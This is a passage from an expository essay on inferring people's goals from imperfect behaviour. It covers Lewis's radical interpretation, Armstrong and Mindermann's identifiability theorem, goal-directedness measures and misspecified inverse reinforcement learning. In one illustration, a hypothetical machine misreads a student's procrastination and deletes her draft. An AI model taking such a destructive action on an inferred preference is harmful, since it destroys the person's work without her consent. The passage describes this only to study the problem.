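| Spread evenly from −3 to 3 | 30% | 80% | 93% |
| Spread evenly from −1 to 3 | 40% | 84% | 95% |
| Always 2 | 9% | 71% | 95% |
| Average width of the interval | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.33 |

Assuming no difference identifies the answer and gives the narrowest interval, but that interval usually misses the true value. The Bayesian interval contains the true value as often as it should when its prior matches the simulated world, but less often when the world is more varied than the prior. Gustafson and Greenland recommend running simulations like this one to see how much the results depend on that match. A simulation can't show which row of the table describes the real world, though. For a survey,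 a researcher could find out by tracking down some of the people who didn't answer. That check isn't possible if a person's goal is never revealed.

### Choosing, averaging or guarding against the worst

A bank that has to act can deal with the remaining uncertainty in different ways. Suppose it has narrowed the saver down to two readings. Either he wants to save and gives in to temptation at the shops, or he enjoys the shopping and is making no mistake. The bank can block his spending, send him a reminder, or do nothing. Put the gains to him as follows, on a scale that the bank accepts for both readings:

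| Action | He wants to save | He enjoys the shopping |
|---|---|---|
| Block the spending | 1 | −1 |
| Send a reminder | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

Let $p$ be the probability that he wants to save. A bank that settles on the more probable reading blocks his spending whenever $p$ exceeds 0.5. A bank that averages over both readings expects a block to gain him $2p-1$ and a reminder to gain him $0.5p-0.1$, so it blocks only if $p$ exceeds 0.6 and sends a reminder if $p$ is between 0.2 and 0.6. At 0.55, the first bank blocks his spending and the second sends a reminder. Averaging does better here because the reminder is fairly good under one reading and nearly harmless under the other, while a bank that has discarded the less probable reading has no reason to send one.

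Averaging still needs a value for $p$, which can't be inferred from the man's behaviour. Some evidence suggests that a good prior helps. Gustafson (2011), in *Bayesian Inference in Partially Identified Models*, considers drug trials in which some patients ignore their assigned treatment, so the data only narrow the drug's average effect to an interval. With unlimited data, the posterior density at the true effect was typically about 12 per cent higher than the density of a uniform distribution over the interval. But he drew the true effects from the same prior he used in the analysis, so the result measures how much a prior helps when it is known to be right.

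A bank that considers only the worst case doesn't need $p$. A block could leave the man worse off by 1 and a reminder by 0.1, so the bank does nothing, however likely it is that he wants to save. If it minimises its largest possible regret instead, it sends a reminder, because the largest regret is 0.6 for a reminder and 1 for blocking or doing nothing. There is therefore more than one worst-case rule. The choice also depends on which readings are listed, because one far-fetched reading in which reminders torment him would be enough to rule them out.

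Giacomini and Kitagawa (2021), in *Robust Bayesian Inference for Set-Identified Models*, propose a method between these extremes. They use one prior for the part that the data can correct and many for the part that they can't, which gives a range of posteriors. In *Estimation Under Ambiguity*, Giacomini, Kitagawa and Uhlig start from a benchmark prior, consider the priors near it, and pick the decision with the best worst-case expected result across them. If the bank thinks that $p$ is between 0.65 and 0.8, it should block the spending under this rule. If it allows anything from 0.5 to 0.8, it should send a reminder, and if it allows values down to 0.1, it should do nothing. The data don't determine how wide the range should be, so the bank has to defend its range just as it would have had to defend a single prior.

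An analyst can also use Bayesian inference in reverse, to calculate how much prior probability a conclusion needs. Giacomini and colleagues do this for the claim that a country's output falls after its central bank tightens monetary policy. They find that, in a standard model, an economist can support the claim only by giving a probability above 0.05 to the assumption that prices don't react to the policy immediately. For the saver, the corresponding figure is 0.6. Someone who thinks the probability that he wants to save is below 0.6 should oppose the block, and further records of his spending won't settle the disagreement.

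## Lewis's Karl and the assumptions that could select one interpretation

The bank needs a probability that the saver wants to save, and it can't get one from his behaviour. Philosophers have long looked for principles that would provide one. In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) imagines that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, including how he moves, what light and sound reach him, the state of every particle in his body, and what all of these would have been in other circumstances. We don't yet know what he believes, what he wants or what his words mean.

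Lewis gives us the physical facts about Karl, which include the workings of Karl's brain and so go far beyond his policy. He asks how these facts determine Karl's beliefs, desires and meanings ("how do the facts determine these facts?"), not how anyone could find out what Karl thinks. He assumes that two physically identical people could not differ in their beliefs, desires or meanings.

### Six principles

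Lewis starts from common sense. Everyone accepts certain platitudes about people, such as that they try to get what they want. In his view these platitudes define belief and desire, so that a set of states counts as Karl's beliefs and desires if it more or less fits them. He sorts them into six principles:

- Charity: Karl believes and desires what he ought to, by our standards, allowing for his evidence and upbringing.
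- Rationalization: his beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does.
- Truthfulness: he tries to say things only when they are true, and expects the same of others.
- Generativity: a finite and fairly simple set of rules gives the meanings of his sentences.
- Manifestation: what he believes normally shows in what he is disposed to say.
- The Triangle Principle: his beliefs and desires are the same whether we state them in his language or in ours.

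Lewis took the principle of charity from Donald Davidson, who wanted an interpreter to find Karl "consistent, a believer of truths, and a lover of the good". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* divides the principle into coherence and correspondence. Roughly, coherence means that the interpreter should find Karl's attitudes consistent with one another, and correspondence means that the interpreter should find Karl responding to the same features of the world as the interpreter does.

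Lewis's own version of charity is less strict than a requirement that beliefs be true. It requires a single method of learning that would lead from our evidence to our beliefs and from Karl's evidence to Karl's. This could separate the commuter's belief from her dislike of getting wet. If she has kept an accurate record of the weather, and it rains on three such mornings in ten, we should infer that she puts the chance of rain at 0.3, and so that her dislike of a soaking is 10. If she relies on an app that doubles every probability, and has had no chance to discover the error, we should infer 0.6 and 5. Rational expectations, the assumption economists make about Zurcher, is stricter because it doesn't allow for beliefs distorted by an unreliable source.

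Davidson starts with the sentences Karl accepts and works out what they mean and what he believes at the same time. Lewis prefers to work out Karl's beliefs and desires first, from everything he does, and only then what his words mean. Lewis thinks Davidson's order relies too much on language and too little on the rest of Karl's behaviour.

### Charity against rationality

Each principle can serve as a prior that gives more probability to the interpretations that conform to it. Only charity and rationalization bear directly on the saver, who puts $200 aside on payday and spends another $200 at the shops the next day. They judge the five readings of him as follows:

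| Reading | Does he act on good reasons? | Does he want what we would want? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary: wants to save, gives in at the shops | Only on payday | Yes |
| Indifferent: wants nothing | No action is better than another | No |
| Greedy: wants to do whatever he does | Always | In part |
| Greedy, negated: wants to do the opposite | Never | Hardly |
| Ordinary, negated: hates saving | Only at the shops | No |

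Rationalization by itself favours the greedy reading over the ordinary one. It may even favour the indifferent reading, because Lewis's decision-theoretic version requires only that Karl's action be one of the best available, and all actions are equally good for a man who wants nothing. Lewis's informal version requires good reasons, so it would rule out the indifferent reading. Charity rules out both the indifferent reading and the one in which the man hates saving.

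The ordinary and greedy readings each do better on one principle, and Lewis doesn't say how much weight each principle gets. Suppose an interpretation becomes 10 times less probable if it has the man leave the shopping without a good reason, and 50 times less probable if it gives him the odd desire to save on one day and spend on the next. The ordinary reading is then 5 times as probable as the greedy one. If the odd desire makes an interpretation only 5 times less probable, the greedy reading is twice as probable as the ordinary one. Lewis accepts that desires can be indeterminate when no interpretation fits every principle and several compromises are available. One of his examples is a compulsive thief, whose case is much like the saver's.

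Charity also makes the answer depend on the interpreter's own values. A banker who thinks everyone ought to save will tend to conclude that everyone wants to. Lewis anticipates the complaint that "ought" here only means "ought in our opinion", and asks whether we should go by an opinion we don't hold. That is a fair reply to someone who wants a prior free of opinions, but the banker may still misread a customer with unusual tastes.

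### A hidden fact, or no fact at all

When two interpretations fit someone's behaviour equally well, either one of them is true and we can't tell which, or nothing makes one true rather than the other. The previous sections mostly took the first view. On that view, Mr Smith either gave his wife an even chance of surviving or he didn't, even if we couldn't tell from his bets.

The second view goes back to W. V. Quine's work on translation. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, it implies that there is no single correct way to determine a person's meanings and beliefs. Daniel Dennett took a related position. His **intentional stance** is the strategy of treating something as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicting that it will act accordingly. Dennett held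 that anything whose behaviour this strategy reliably predicts has beliefs, and that if two interpretations predict the behaviour equally well, there need not be a deeper fact that makes one of them correct.

Lewis grants that there may be no fact about what Karl believes or wants if every interpretation has to compromise between the principles. But he refuses to believe that two interpretations could both fit all the principles perfectly and still disagree about Karl's beliefs or desires. If someone proved that they could, he would conclude that "we have not yet found all the constraints". Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem doesn't prove this, because it uses only a person's policy, while Lewis's principles apply to the person's whole physical make-up and history.

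The choice of view affects what a posterior means. If there is a hidden fact about whether the man wants to save, a probability of 2/3 that he does is an estimate about that fact, and new evidence might show that it was a poor one. If there is no such fact, the 2/3 isn't a probability of anything being true, and more investigation won't help. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) suggests two ways of describing Karl when the best interpretations tie. We can credit him with only the attitudes on which they agree or, more daringly, with all the attitudes that any of them assigns. If the ordinary and greedy readings tie, the bank following the first policy would protect the payday savings, which he wants under both, and leave the shopping alone. Under the second policy, he both wants and doesn't want to spend the other $200, which gives the bank no guidance.

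### Beliefs that stop at the edge of a bubble

The rival interpretations so far have differed over what Karl wants or how likely he thinks something is. Williams (2016), in *Representational Scepticism*, develops a puzzle, first sketched by Lewis in 1984, about whether Karl has beliefs about the wider world at all. Karl sees banknotes on the far end of a seesaw. He hits the near end, and the notes fly up to where he can catch them. On the sensible interpretation, he thinks he lives in an ordinary world and wants to be rich in it. On the rival interpretation, he thinks things behave normally only within a few hundred miles of him, and he wants to be rich in a world like that. Both interpretations give him a good reason to hit the seesaw.

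Williams extends the trick to everything Karl does by grouping together the possible worlds that no evidence or action of Karl's could tell apart. Karl's beliefs and desires can then change in any way within each group, as long as the group's total probability and average value stay the same. For example, a politician deciding whether to announce a tax is nearly certain that the world beyond her surroundings is normal, but allows a small chance that it is full of hellfire. In the last two columns, the two worlds in which she makes the announcement swap probabilities and values.

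| World | Probability | Value | Probability after the exchange | Value after the exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, announces | 0.49 | 10 | 0.01 | −100 |
| Normal, says nothing | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0 |
| Hellfire, announces | 0.01 | −100 | 0.49 | 10 |
| Hellfire, says nothing | 0.01 | −100 | 0.01 | −100 |

(Williams prints 0.48 where the table has 0.49, but his totals require 0.49.)

Evidential decision theory values an action by averaging over the worlds in which she takes it. Before the exchange, announcing the tax is worth $(0.49 \times 10 - 0.01 \times 100)/0.5 = 7.8$ and saying nothing is worth −2. Both values are the same after the exchange, although she now thinks hellfire is as likely as not.

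The exchange fails under causal decision theory, which Lewis preferred. In that theory, an action's value is the average of its values against each background, weighted by how likely the background is, since she can't affect which one holds. The exchange raises the chance of hellfire from 0.02 to 0.5, so the value of announcing drops from 7.8 to −45, and the value of saying nothing from −2 to −50. She would still make the announcement, but by a smaller margin. If announcing also made things worse for her by 7 whatever the world was like, she would do it before the exchange but not after. Williams repairs the argument by exchanging whole backgrounds, swapping both hellfire worlds with both normal ones. She is then 98 per cent sure of hellfire, and announcing is worth 7.8 again.

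Lewis thought the puzzle called for a further constraint, and appealed to **natural properties**. Some properties, such as mass and charge, belong to fundamental physics, and others are more natural the more briefly they can be defined in those terms. An interpretation is better if it gives Karl thoughts about more natural properties. Philosophers have mostly applied this idea to words. *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility* describes a rival theory of French that uses an arbitrary shuffle to pair each thing with another, and in which "est blanche" applies to a thing if the thing it is paired with is white. If the rest of the theory is adjusted to match, every sentence keeps its truth conditions. But as *Lewisian naturalness* explains, the shuffle makes the definitions longer, which counts against the rival.

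As a prior, naturalness resembles a preference for short programs, but it applies only to what Karl thinks about, not to how he reasons. This makes it slightly more useful than that preference against the degenerate readings of the saver. In a realistic case, the greedy reading gives the saver a desire that can be defined only by specifying his entire policy, and naturalness counts heavily against that. It does not count against the sign flip, because hating saving is as natural as liking it, or against the indifferent reading, which gives him no desires to define. Williams sympathises with the general strategy but warns that it is much harder to apply to thoughts than to words unless thoughts are like sentences.

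Williams's own remedy is a stricter standard of rationality. A person can be consistent and choose effective means to their ends, yet still be unreasonable. Williams therefore wants the interpretation that makes Karl as responsive as possible to good reasons, in both his beliefs and his actions. Somebody with ordinary evidence who believes in a void beyond the horizon has ignored good reasons for thinking that the world continues there. Karl may still hold unreasonable beliefs, but an interpreter shouldn't give him more of them than the facts require. This standard rules out the bubble interpretation, and it would rule out interpreting a man as hating saving for no reason. But the interpreter has to know what counts as a good reason, and Karl's behaviour doesn't reveal that.

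### Regret, and what other people think

Armstrong and Mindermann, working in machine learning, similarly conclude that an observer needs **normative assumptions**, which are assumptions about what counts as a mistake or a plausible desire. Nobody could deduce these assumptions from observations alone.

Armstrong has explored regret as one candidate. Assume that people regret an action exactly when it was a mistake by their own reward, and suppose the saver regrets his shopping the same evening but never regrets his payday transfer. The ordinary reading is the only one of the five on which his shopping is his only mistake, so the assumption selects it.

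The assumption is essential because his policy already includes sighing over his receipts, so the degenerate readings reproduce the sighs too. It is also not quite true. A commuter may regret carrying her umbrella on a day that stays dry, although carrying it was sensible. We could count only the regret that a person would still feel after reflecting on what they knew when they chose. Even then, a man whose parents taught him that all pleasure is wasteful may regret things that were good for him.

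People's judgements of one another are another source. Armstrong and Mindermann observe that people call each other irrational and often agree about it, and infer that they must share normative assumptions. For example, hardly anyone thinks that anchoring, such as bidding more for chocolate after seeing a high number, is just an unusual taste. In *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, his informal version of the argument, Armstrong asks what makes us so sure. Perhaps we are sure because few bidders would defend the higher price once they knew where it came from. But people can also agree because they share a prejudice, as when a whole town considers a shy man irrational for avoiding parties.

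*normative assumptions need not be complex* argues that such assumptions can be simple and still lead an observer to a reasonable reward. A short rule that worked from the man's policy alone would refute the conjecture that the ordinary reading is far more complex than the policy. The conjecture can survive only if the rule also needs something else, such as data about his brain or his neighbours' opinions. Either way, the observer still has to choose the rule, because equally short rules lead to other readings.

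Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argues that finding a good rule is the main difficulty. He imagines that we have unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after every possible sequence of observations, and that we must find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He calls this the "easy" goal inference problem because it leaves out all the practical obstacles, but he considers it wide open.

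A more accurate model is usually better, but a perfectly accurate model of a person only reproduces that person. To do better than the saver at getting what he wants, the bank needs a model of his errors, which specifies the parts of his behaviour to discard. Christiano therefore calls the error model "the main affair". He doubts that describing how people fall short of rationality will be any easier than describing them completely. He also doesn't expect cognitive science to solve the problem, since it might well show that the question wasn't well defined. And if the brain is optimising anything in particular, it is most likely reproductive success, which isn't the answer anyone wants.

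Christiano accepts that simple error models work in narrow settings but doubts that they are good enough for designing a city or running a company. For example, a satnav that treats a driver's detours as random mistakes will usually get her where she wants to go. One reader suggested that when a person's preferences are unclear, a machine should increase their ability to act for themselves. For the saver, that might mean an account that he can lock or unlock. This is a sensible way to limit the damage, but it assumes that being able to choose is good for him. Someone who gives in to temptation might be better off without the option.

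### Looking inside the head

Lewis allows us to know more about Karl than his behaviour, and the additional facts could matter a great deal. Three men might all save on payday and spend at the shops. The first man's brain compares the long-term results of saving and spending and ranks saving higher both times, but at the shops he reacts to the window display before the comparison can affect what he does. The second man's brain also compares them, but ranks spending higher once he is at the shops. The third man makes no comparison and has simply acquired two habits. A sufficiently good brain scan would distinguish the three cases, which look a lot like the ordinary, greedy and indifferent readings.

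The three mechanisms give different probabilities to the results of the scan, so we can use Bayes' rule to choose between them. But the rule can't establish that the slow comparison is what the first man wants and the fast reaction is a lapse. Someone else could say that the reaction shows what he really enjoys and the comparison is a lesson his parents drilled into him. In an online exchange, Steven Byrnes asked Armstrong whether a perfect model of the brain would help, and guessed that Armstrong would say no, unless we also had a function that maps the state of the brain to the person's beliefs, preferences and biases. *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* gives much the same answer, that the wiring might teach us more, but only with extra assumptions.

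A scan may not rule out the sign flip either, because we can call whatever quantity the comparison computes "dislike" and say that the man picks the option with the most of it. Lewis has a good reply. If the platitudes define desire as a state that tends to make people bring about what they desire, then a state that reliably leads people to save is a desire to save. On that view, calling it a hatred of saving misuses the word rather than making an improbable claim about the man's desires. The reply works less well for the fast reaction and the slow comparison, because both tend to produce what they favour.

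### Goals that save more than they cost

The degenerate readings also lack what makes talk of goals useful. Dennett's strategy works because a short description of what somebody wants can predict a great deal of behaviour. The observer needs the man's whole policy to write down the greedy reward, so the reward is not a shorter way to predict what he does.

*Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin* measures this as the complexity of an agent's behaviour minus the complexity of the simplest utility function that corresponds to it. A large difference means that a purpose describes the agent much better than a list of its habits would.

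Vanessa Kosoy has proposed a more demanding version, which asks how much work it takes to pursue the goal as well as the agent does. Take a utility function $U$ and a set of beliefs $\zeta$, and consider every policy $\pi'$ that would do at least as well as the agent's by those standards. The agent's score for that goal is

$$g = \min_{\pi'} C(\pi') - C(U) - C(\zeta)$$

where $C$ measures complexity, and the agent's overall score is the highest it gets for any goal and beliefs. (Kosoy measures the complexity of beliefs by their distance from a simplicity prior.) In one version $C$ also includes a charge for time and memory. Without such a charge, a short program that searched every possible game of chess would count as a simple way to play perfectly.

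Suppose that the rules and aim of chess take 10,000 bits to describe, and that the simplest policy that plays as well as some grandmaster takes a million. Wanting to win then gives her a score of 990,000. The greedy reading, on which she wants to make exactly the moves she makes, scores about zero because its reward is about as complex as her policy. A constant reward does no better, because any trivial policy earns as much of it. Wanting to lose also scores low, because almost anybody can do at least as well by resigning. The measure therefore rules out all the degenerate readings, but only because it considers just how well a policy serves a goal, which excludes planners that act against their goals.

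The saver's case shows a drawback of this measure. If the goal is to save, the policy "always save" does better than he does and is about as simple as a policy can be, so his score is zero or less. The measure can detect goals that are hard to pursue and that people pursue well, but not an easy goal that somebody fails at, which is where the bank most needs help. People in general might also score poorly. *Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin* warns that there may be no utility function that expresses human decisions much more simply than a catalogue of evolved habits does.

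A critic pointed out that two different goals could still lead to the same best policy. Kosoy answered that the aim is to produce behaviour that serves the agent's true goal, ideally better than the agent can with its own limited computing power, and not necessarily to learn that goal. The remaining ambiguity is then harmless only if the goals also lead to the same best policy for a more capable agent. Kosoy has conjectured that sufficiently intelligent agents have well-defined goals in roughly this sense, but thinks the first formal statement of the conjecture is probably false.

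*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) requires the investigator to choose in advance what the agent's utility may depend on. In its example, a mouse always moves towards the cheese. The investigator assumes that the mouse's utility depends only on whether it gets the cheese, works out how a mouse with that aim would move, and measures how well this predicts the real mouse's movements. This assumption rules out the greedy reading, in which the mouse is rewarded for the movements themselves. However, the investigator has to propose the target, and getting the cheese is much easier to guess than a target that would sum up a person's aims in life.

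### Interpreting everyone at once

All these proposals treat one agent at a time, which Lewis came to think was a mistake. In the postscript, he compares Karl to a mass-produced pocket calculator. In calculators of that model, a certain hardware state means that register 17 holds the number 6099241494, because of the role the state plays in the calculator's workings. If one calculator is defective, so that the state no longer plays its normal role, we still say that the number is in the register. Lewis argues that, in the same way, the right interpretation of Karl is the one given by the best scheme for interpreting his whole kind, even if it fits Karl himself rather badly.

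This supports the ordinary reading of the saver. If a certain brain state leads most people to save when they can, then he wants to save when he is in that state at the shops, even though it has no effect on him there. But the answer depends on which kind of person he is, because the state usually has no effect on compulsive shoppers at the shops, and a scheme made for them might not call it a desire to save. Lewis counts this as one more source of indeterminacy.

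Pooling people might also seem to rescue the simplicity prior by favouring a shared planner over the degenerate readings. Suppose that 1,000 people share a planner that takes a million bits to describe, and each has a reward that takes 10,000. Describing each person separately takes about a billion bits, while describing the planner once and then listing the rewards takes 11 million.

It favours the shared planner over 1,000 separate ones, but not over the degenerate readings. The following argument is an inference from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. A programmer can take the 11-million-bit description, run the planner on each reward to get each person's policy, and apply the same short conversion to every policy. The conversion appears in the program only once, however many people there are. If it takes 300 bits, the greedy reading of the whole population takes at most 11,000,300 bits,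 or 0.3 bits more per person. Similarly, two minus signs, one for the planner and one for the rewards, turn the ordinary reading of everyone into its negative. If the ordinary reading of one person is 10 bits shorter than its negative, the ordinary reading of 1,000 people is also about 10 bits shorter than its negative.

Assuming that everyone has the same planner doesn't exclude these readings either. The greedy planner is the same for everyone, and so is the negated one. The original indifferent reading does fail, because a planner that ignores its reward can't return different policies for different people. But the programmer can give each person a slightly different meaningless reward that identifies them, and have the planner use it to look up that person's policy.

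Restricting the allowed rewards and planners works better. Requiring a reward to value $200 of savings equally on payday and at the shops rules out both the greedy reading of the saver and its negative, although it would give the wrong result for a man whose bank pays a bonus only on payday deposits. Requiring planners to respond to the values a reward assigns to outcomes, and not merely to which reward it is, rules out the lookup.

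Both restrictions still allow the sign flip, but here pooling does help. If an arbitrary half of the 1,000 people have the flipped planner, the population takes about 1,000 extra bits to describe, because the program must specify which half. A simplicity prior therefore strongly favours giving everyone the same sign, but it does not determine which sign. The observer may be able to assume what one person wants, for instance that a tennis professional wants to win. If she then wins far more often than someone trying to lose would, he can infer her sign and, very probably, that of the other 999.

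## Programs that infer goals from people who make mistakes

A program that infers what people want must include some assumption about how they make mistakes. The simplest assumption is that mistakes are random. But a man who smokes every day and wishes he could quit is making the same mistake repeatedly, and a program that assumes mistakes are random will conclude that he wants to smoke. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) used this example to argue for more realistic assumptions, and wrote an early program that infers preferences, false beliefs and weakness of will together.

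### Two routes to lunch

In Evans and colleagues' main example, Alice sets off along the shortest path to a vegetarian café, but turns off on the way and eats at a doughnut shop. She had passed up another branch of the shop closer to where she started. They explain this by **hyperbolic discounting**, in which a meal $d$ steps away counts for $1/(1+kd)$ of its full value.

Suppose that $k$ is 1, doughnuts are worth 10 to Alice and the café is worth 24. At the start, the nearer doughnut shop is four steps away and counts for 2.0, while the café is eight steps away and counts for 2.7, so she heads for the café. Four steps later, she is one step from the other doughnut shop, which now counts for 5.0, and four steps from the café, which counts for 4.8, so she goes to the doughnut shop instead. Evans and colleagues call her naive because she doesn't foresee that her preference will change. Beth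 has the same tastes but foresees the change, so she takes a ten-step detour to the café that avoids the doughnuts. At that distance the café still counts for 2.2, more than the 2.0 for the nearer doughnut shop.

The program uses Bayes' rule to compare many combinations of tastes, beliefs, discounting and random noise. From Alice's path it infers that either her choices are very noisy or she is naive and likes the café slightly more than doughnuts. (With the numbers above, the café has to be worth between 18 and 25.) This range is narrow, so other explanations remain plausible. She may not have known that the nearer doughnut shop was open, or she may prefer the other branch. Beth may have been heading for a noodle shop that turned out to be closed.

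When Evans and colleagues asked 31 people to explain Alice's path and 40 to explain Beth's, the three leading explanations were the same as the program's. Both ranked false beliefs and simple preferences above temptation. In another test, 50 people saw someone eat doughnuts on two trips and go to the café on a third. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that this person preferred the café, whereas a version without time-inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts. Twenty-seven of the 50 people (54 per cent) chose the café, which is hardly different from an even split.

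Even a closer match would show only that the program interprets behaviour as people do. The formula also rests on the normative assumption that the undiscounted value of a meal is what Alice really wants and the pull of nearby doughnuts is temptation. Someone else might say that she just likes doughnuts when she is near them.

### Learning the planner from data

A program that assumes the wrong bias can badly misjudge what a person wants. Suppose a student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after a series of late nights because she underestimated the work. A program that explains all her behaviour by hyperbolic discounting might conclude that she enjoys writing at night. A machine trying to help her might then delete her draft so that she could write it again.

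Rohin Shah and colleagues, who give this example in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the planner from data instead. They used a neural network that takes a map and a reward and returns a policy. The network can be adjusted until its policies match a person's, and the rewards can be adjusted in the same way while the network stays fixed. Since an unrestricted planner can make any reward fit, they assumed that a person plans in the same way on all similar maps, and added one of two further assumptions:

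- The observer knows what the person wants on some of the maps. The program learns the planner from 7,000 of these and then infers the rewards on 1,000 others.
- The person is close to optimal. The network starts as an imitation of a perfect planner, and the program then adjusts the planner and the rewards together on 8,000 maps.

The simulated demonstrators each moved around a grid of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried rewards or penalties. One planned perfectly, two discounted hyperbolically, like Alice and Beth, and one looked only a few steps ahead. Another underestimated the risk of slipping in the wrong direction, and the last overestimated it. Each of the six also had a noisy version. The score is the true reward that a perfect planner would collect by pursuing the inferred reward, as a share of the greatest possible. The averages below, for each group of six, come from the individual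 demonstrators' results.

| Method | Six demonstrators without noise | Six with noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes perfect planning | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Network that assumes random errors | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Network that learns the planner where rewards are known | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Network that starts near-perfect and then learns | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Network that learns with no such start | 3% | 3% | 3% |
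| Exact calculation that assumes near-perfect planning | 96% | 48% | 72% |

Both ways of learning the planner did better on average than both fixed assumptions about it. Without either further assumption, the program recovered almost nothing, as one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem.

The gains were limited because the network only approximates planning. For the perfect demonstrator, an exact calculation obtained 98 per cent of the reward, and the network that had learned from known rewards obtained 87 per cent. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning the bias. Their results support that only for demonstrators without noise. With noisy demonstrators, the exact calculation did much worse than the learned planners because its assumption was wrong.

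### Mistakes that reveal more than good decisions

A person's mistakes can help an observer infer her goals if the observer knows which mistakes she makes. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that an observer can learn more about a person's goals from biased behaviour than from perfect behaviour. In one of their examples, two rewards lie near a hole, one above it and one below. A rational person stays away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so her path doesn't reveal which she prefers. An optimist takes the risk and goes for the larger one.

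Suppose that falling into the hole has a utility of −10 and happens 30 per cent of the time. A reward of 4 isn't worth the risk, since $0.7 \times 4 - 0.3 \times 10 = -0.2$. An optimist who puts the risk at 10 per cent expects to gain 2.6, so she tries for it. An observer who knows how optimistic she is can infer that the reward is worth at least 1.1 to her, and more than the other reward. If the observer instead assumes she has judged the risk correctly, he will infer that the reward is worth at least 4.3, which is more than its true value of 4.

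Chan and colleagues also found that wrongly treating a biased person's errors as random can make inferences about their goal much less accurate. The advantage therefore depends on knowing the bias, which an observer can't learn from the same behaviour without assuming something about the goal.

### Which wrong assumptions do little harm

No assumption about human error will be exactly right, so it matters how wrong an observer's assumption can be before it spoils the inference. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) studies an observer with unlimited data who assumes one planner when the person has another. The observer infers a reward that would produce the observed policy under the assumed planner. The paper examines when this reward has the same best policies as the true one, and when it ranks all policies in the same order.

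| Planner that the observer assumes | Errors that leave the best policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes a best action | None | None, and the ranking may be wrong even if the assumption is right |
| Softmax, with values that assume perfect choices later | Any, if the person takes the best action more often than the others in every state | The wrong amount of noise |
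| Softmax, as in the bus garage | No simple description | The wrong amount of noise |

Suppose a woman orders her favourite of three dishes 50 per cent of the time, her second favourite 10 per cent and her least favourite 40 per cent, perhaps because that dish comes first on the menu. An observer who uses the softmax formula will identify her favourite correctly but rank the other two in the wrong order. This error does no harm unless her favourite is unavailable. The saver is a harder case because, if he wants to save, he takes the worse action every time he is at the shops. Even the entry in the table that allows for the most error doesn't cover him.

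None of the three assumptions guarantees that the observer will find the best policies if the observer is wrong about the person's discount factor or about how the person thinks actions lead to results. This surprised Skalse and Abate, because researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they proved that even a small error in the discount factor can have a large effect, which they had not expected. They measure the difference between two rewards on a scale from 0, for rewards that rank all policies alike, to 1, for exact opposites. For any error, however small, and any threshold below 0.5, some reward produces a difference above that threshold.

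In the bus garage example, the manager's costs could include a scheme that pays him 900 now for each good engine he will have next month and charges him 1,000 when that month arrives. With a discount factor of 0.9, the charge is worth 900 today, so the scheme doesn't affect his decisions, and an observer who thinks the factor is 0.9 can't rule it out. But if the factor is really 0.89, the charge is worth only 890 today. The scheme then gives a profit of 10 on every good engine, far more than the cost of replacing a worn one, so the best policy under the inferred reward would be to replace worn engines every month. If the payments were reversed, the best policy would be never to replace them.

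The guarantee fails because the observer allowed rewards of any form and size. But if he knows that keeping a good engine costs nothing and that upkeep and replacement have fixed costs, using 0.89 instead of 0.9 only changes his estimate of the replacement cost from 2.49 to 2.48 and of the upkeep cost from 1.04 to 1.05.

A similar qualification applies to Skalse and Abate's (2024) result on errors in the observed policy. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, they prove that if a planner responds smoothly to changes in the reward, tiny differences in behaviour can separate opposite goals. Under the softmax formula with $\sigma = 1$, someone who prefers tea to coffee by 0.01 chooses tea 50.25 per cent of the time, and someone with the opposite preference chooses it 49.75 per cent of the time. They note that their proof relies on people who hardly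 care about anything, and that such rewards could be excluded as unlikely. A mistake about such a person would also do her little harm. It would matter more if she cared a great deal but chose carelessly, which can produce the same percentages.

The observer can also be wrong about which options the person had. Skalse and Abate cite a study by Freedman and colleagues in which this error was sometimes catastrophic.

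### A thermostat, and a limit on the damage

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion, although they start with a theorem that sounds just as discouraging. When actions vary continuously, for any set of recorded actions there is a possible person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the observer's model but whose goal the observer gets badly wrong.

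Suppose a woman sets her thermostat to 20.37 degrees. An observer assumes that people's settings are normally distributed around the temperature they like, with a standard deviation of one degree, so he concludes that she likes 20.37. But perhaps people who like 25 degrees choose a setting within 0.00005 degrees of 20.37 once in a thousand times. A setting in that range would then be 25 times as probable from someone who likes 25 degrees as from someone who likes 20.37. So the observer's conclusion can be wrong by nearly five degrees even though his model is wrong about only one choice in a thousand.

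Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely because the odd habit has to match the recorded actions exactly. They rule them out with a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if an action becomes less likely as some part of the reward increases, it must not become more likely again as that part increases further. The thermostat habit breaks the condition, because a setting of 20.37 becomes less likely as the preferred temperature rises above 20.37, then likely again at 25. When both the real planner and the assumed one meet the condition,

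$$E\left[\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2\right] \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\,D$$

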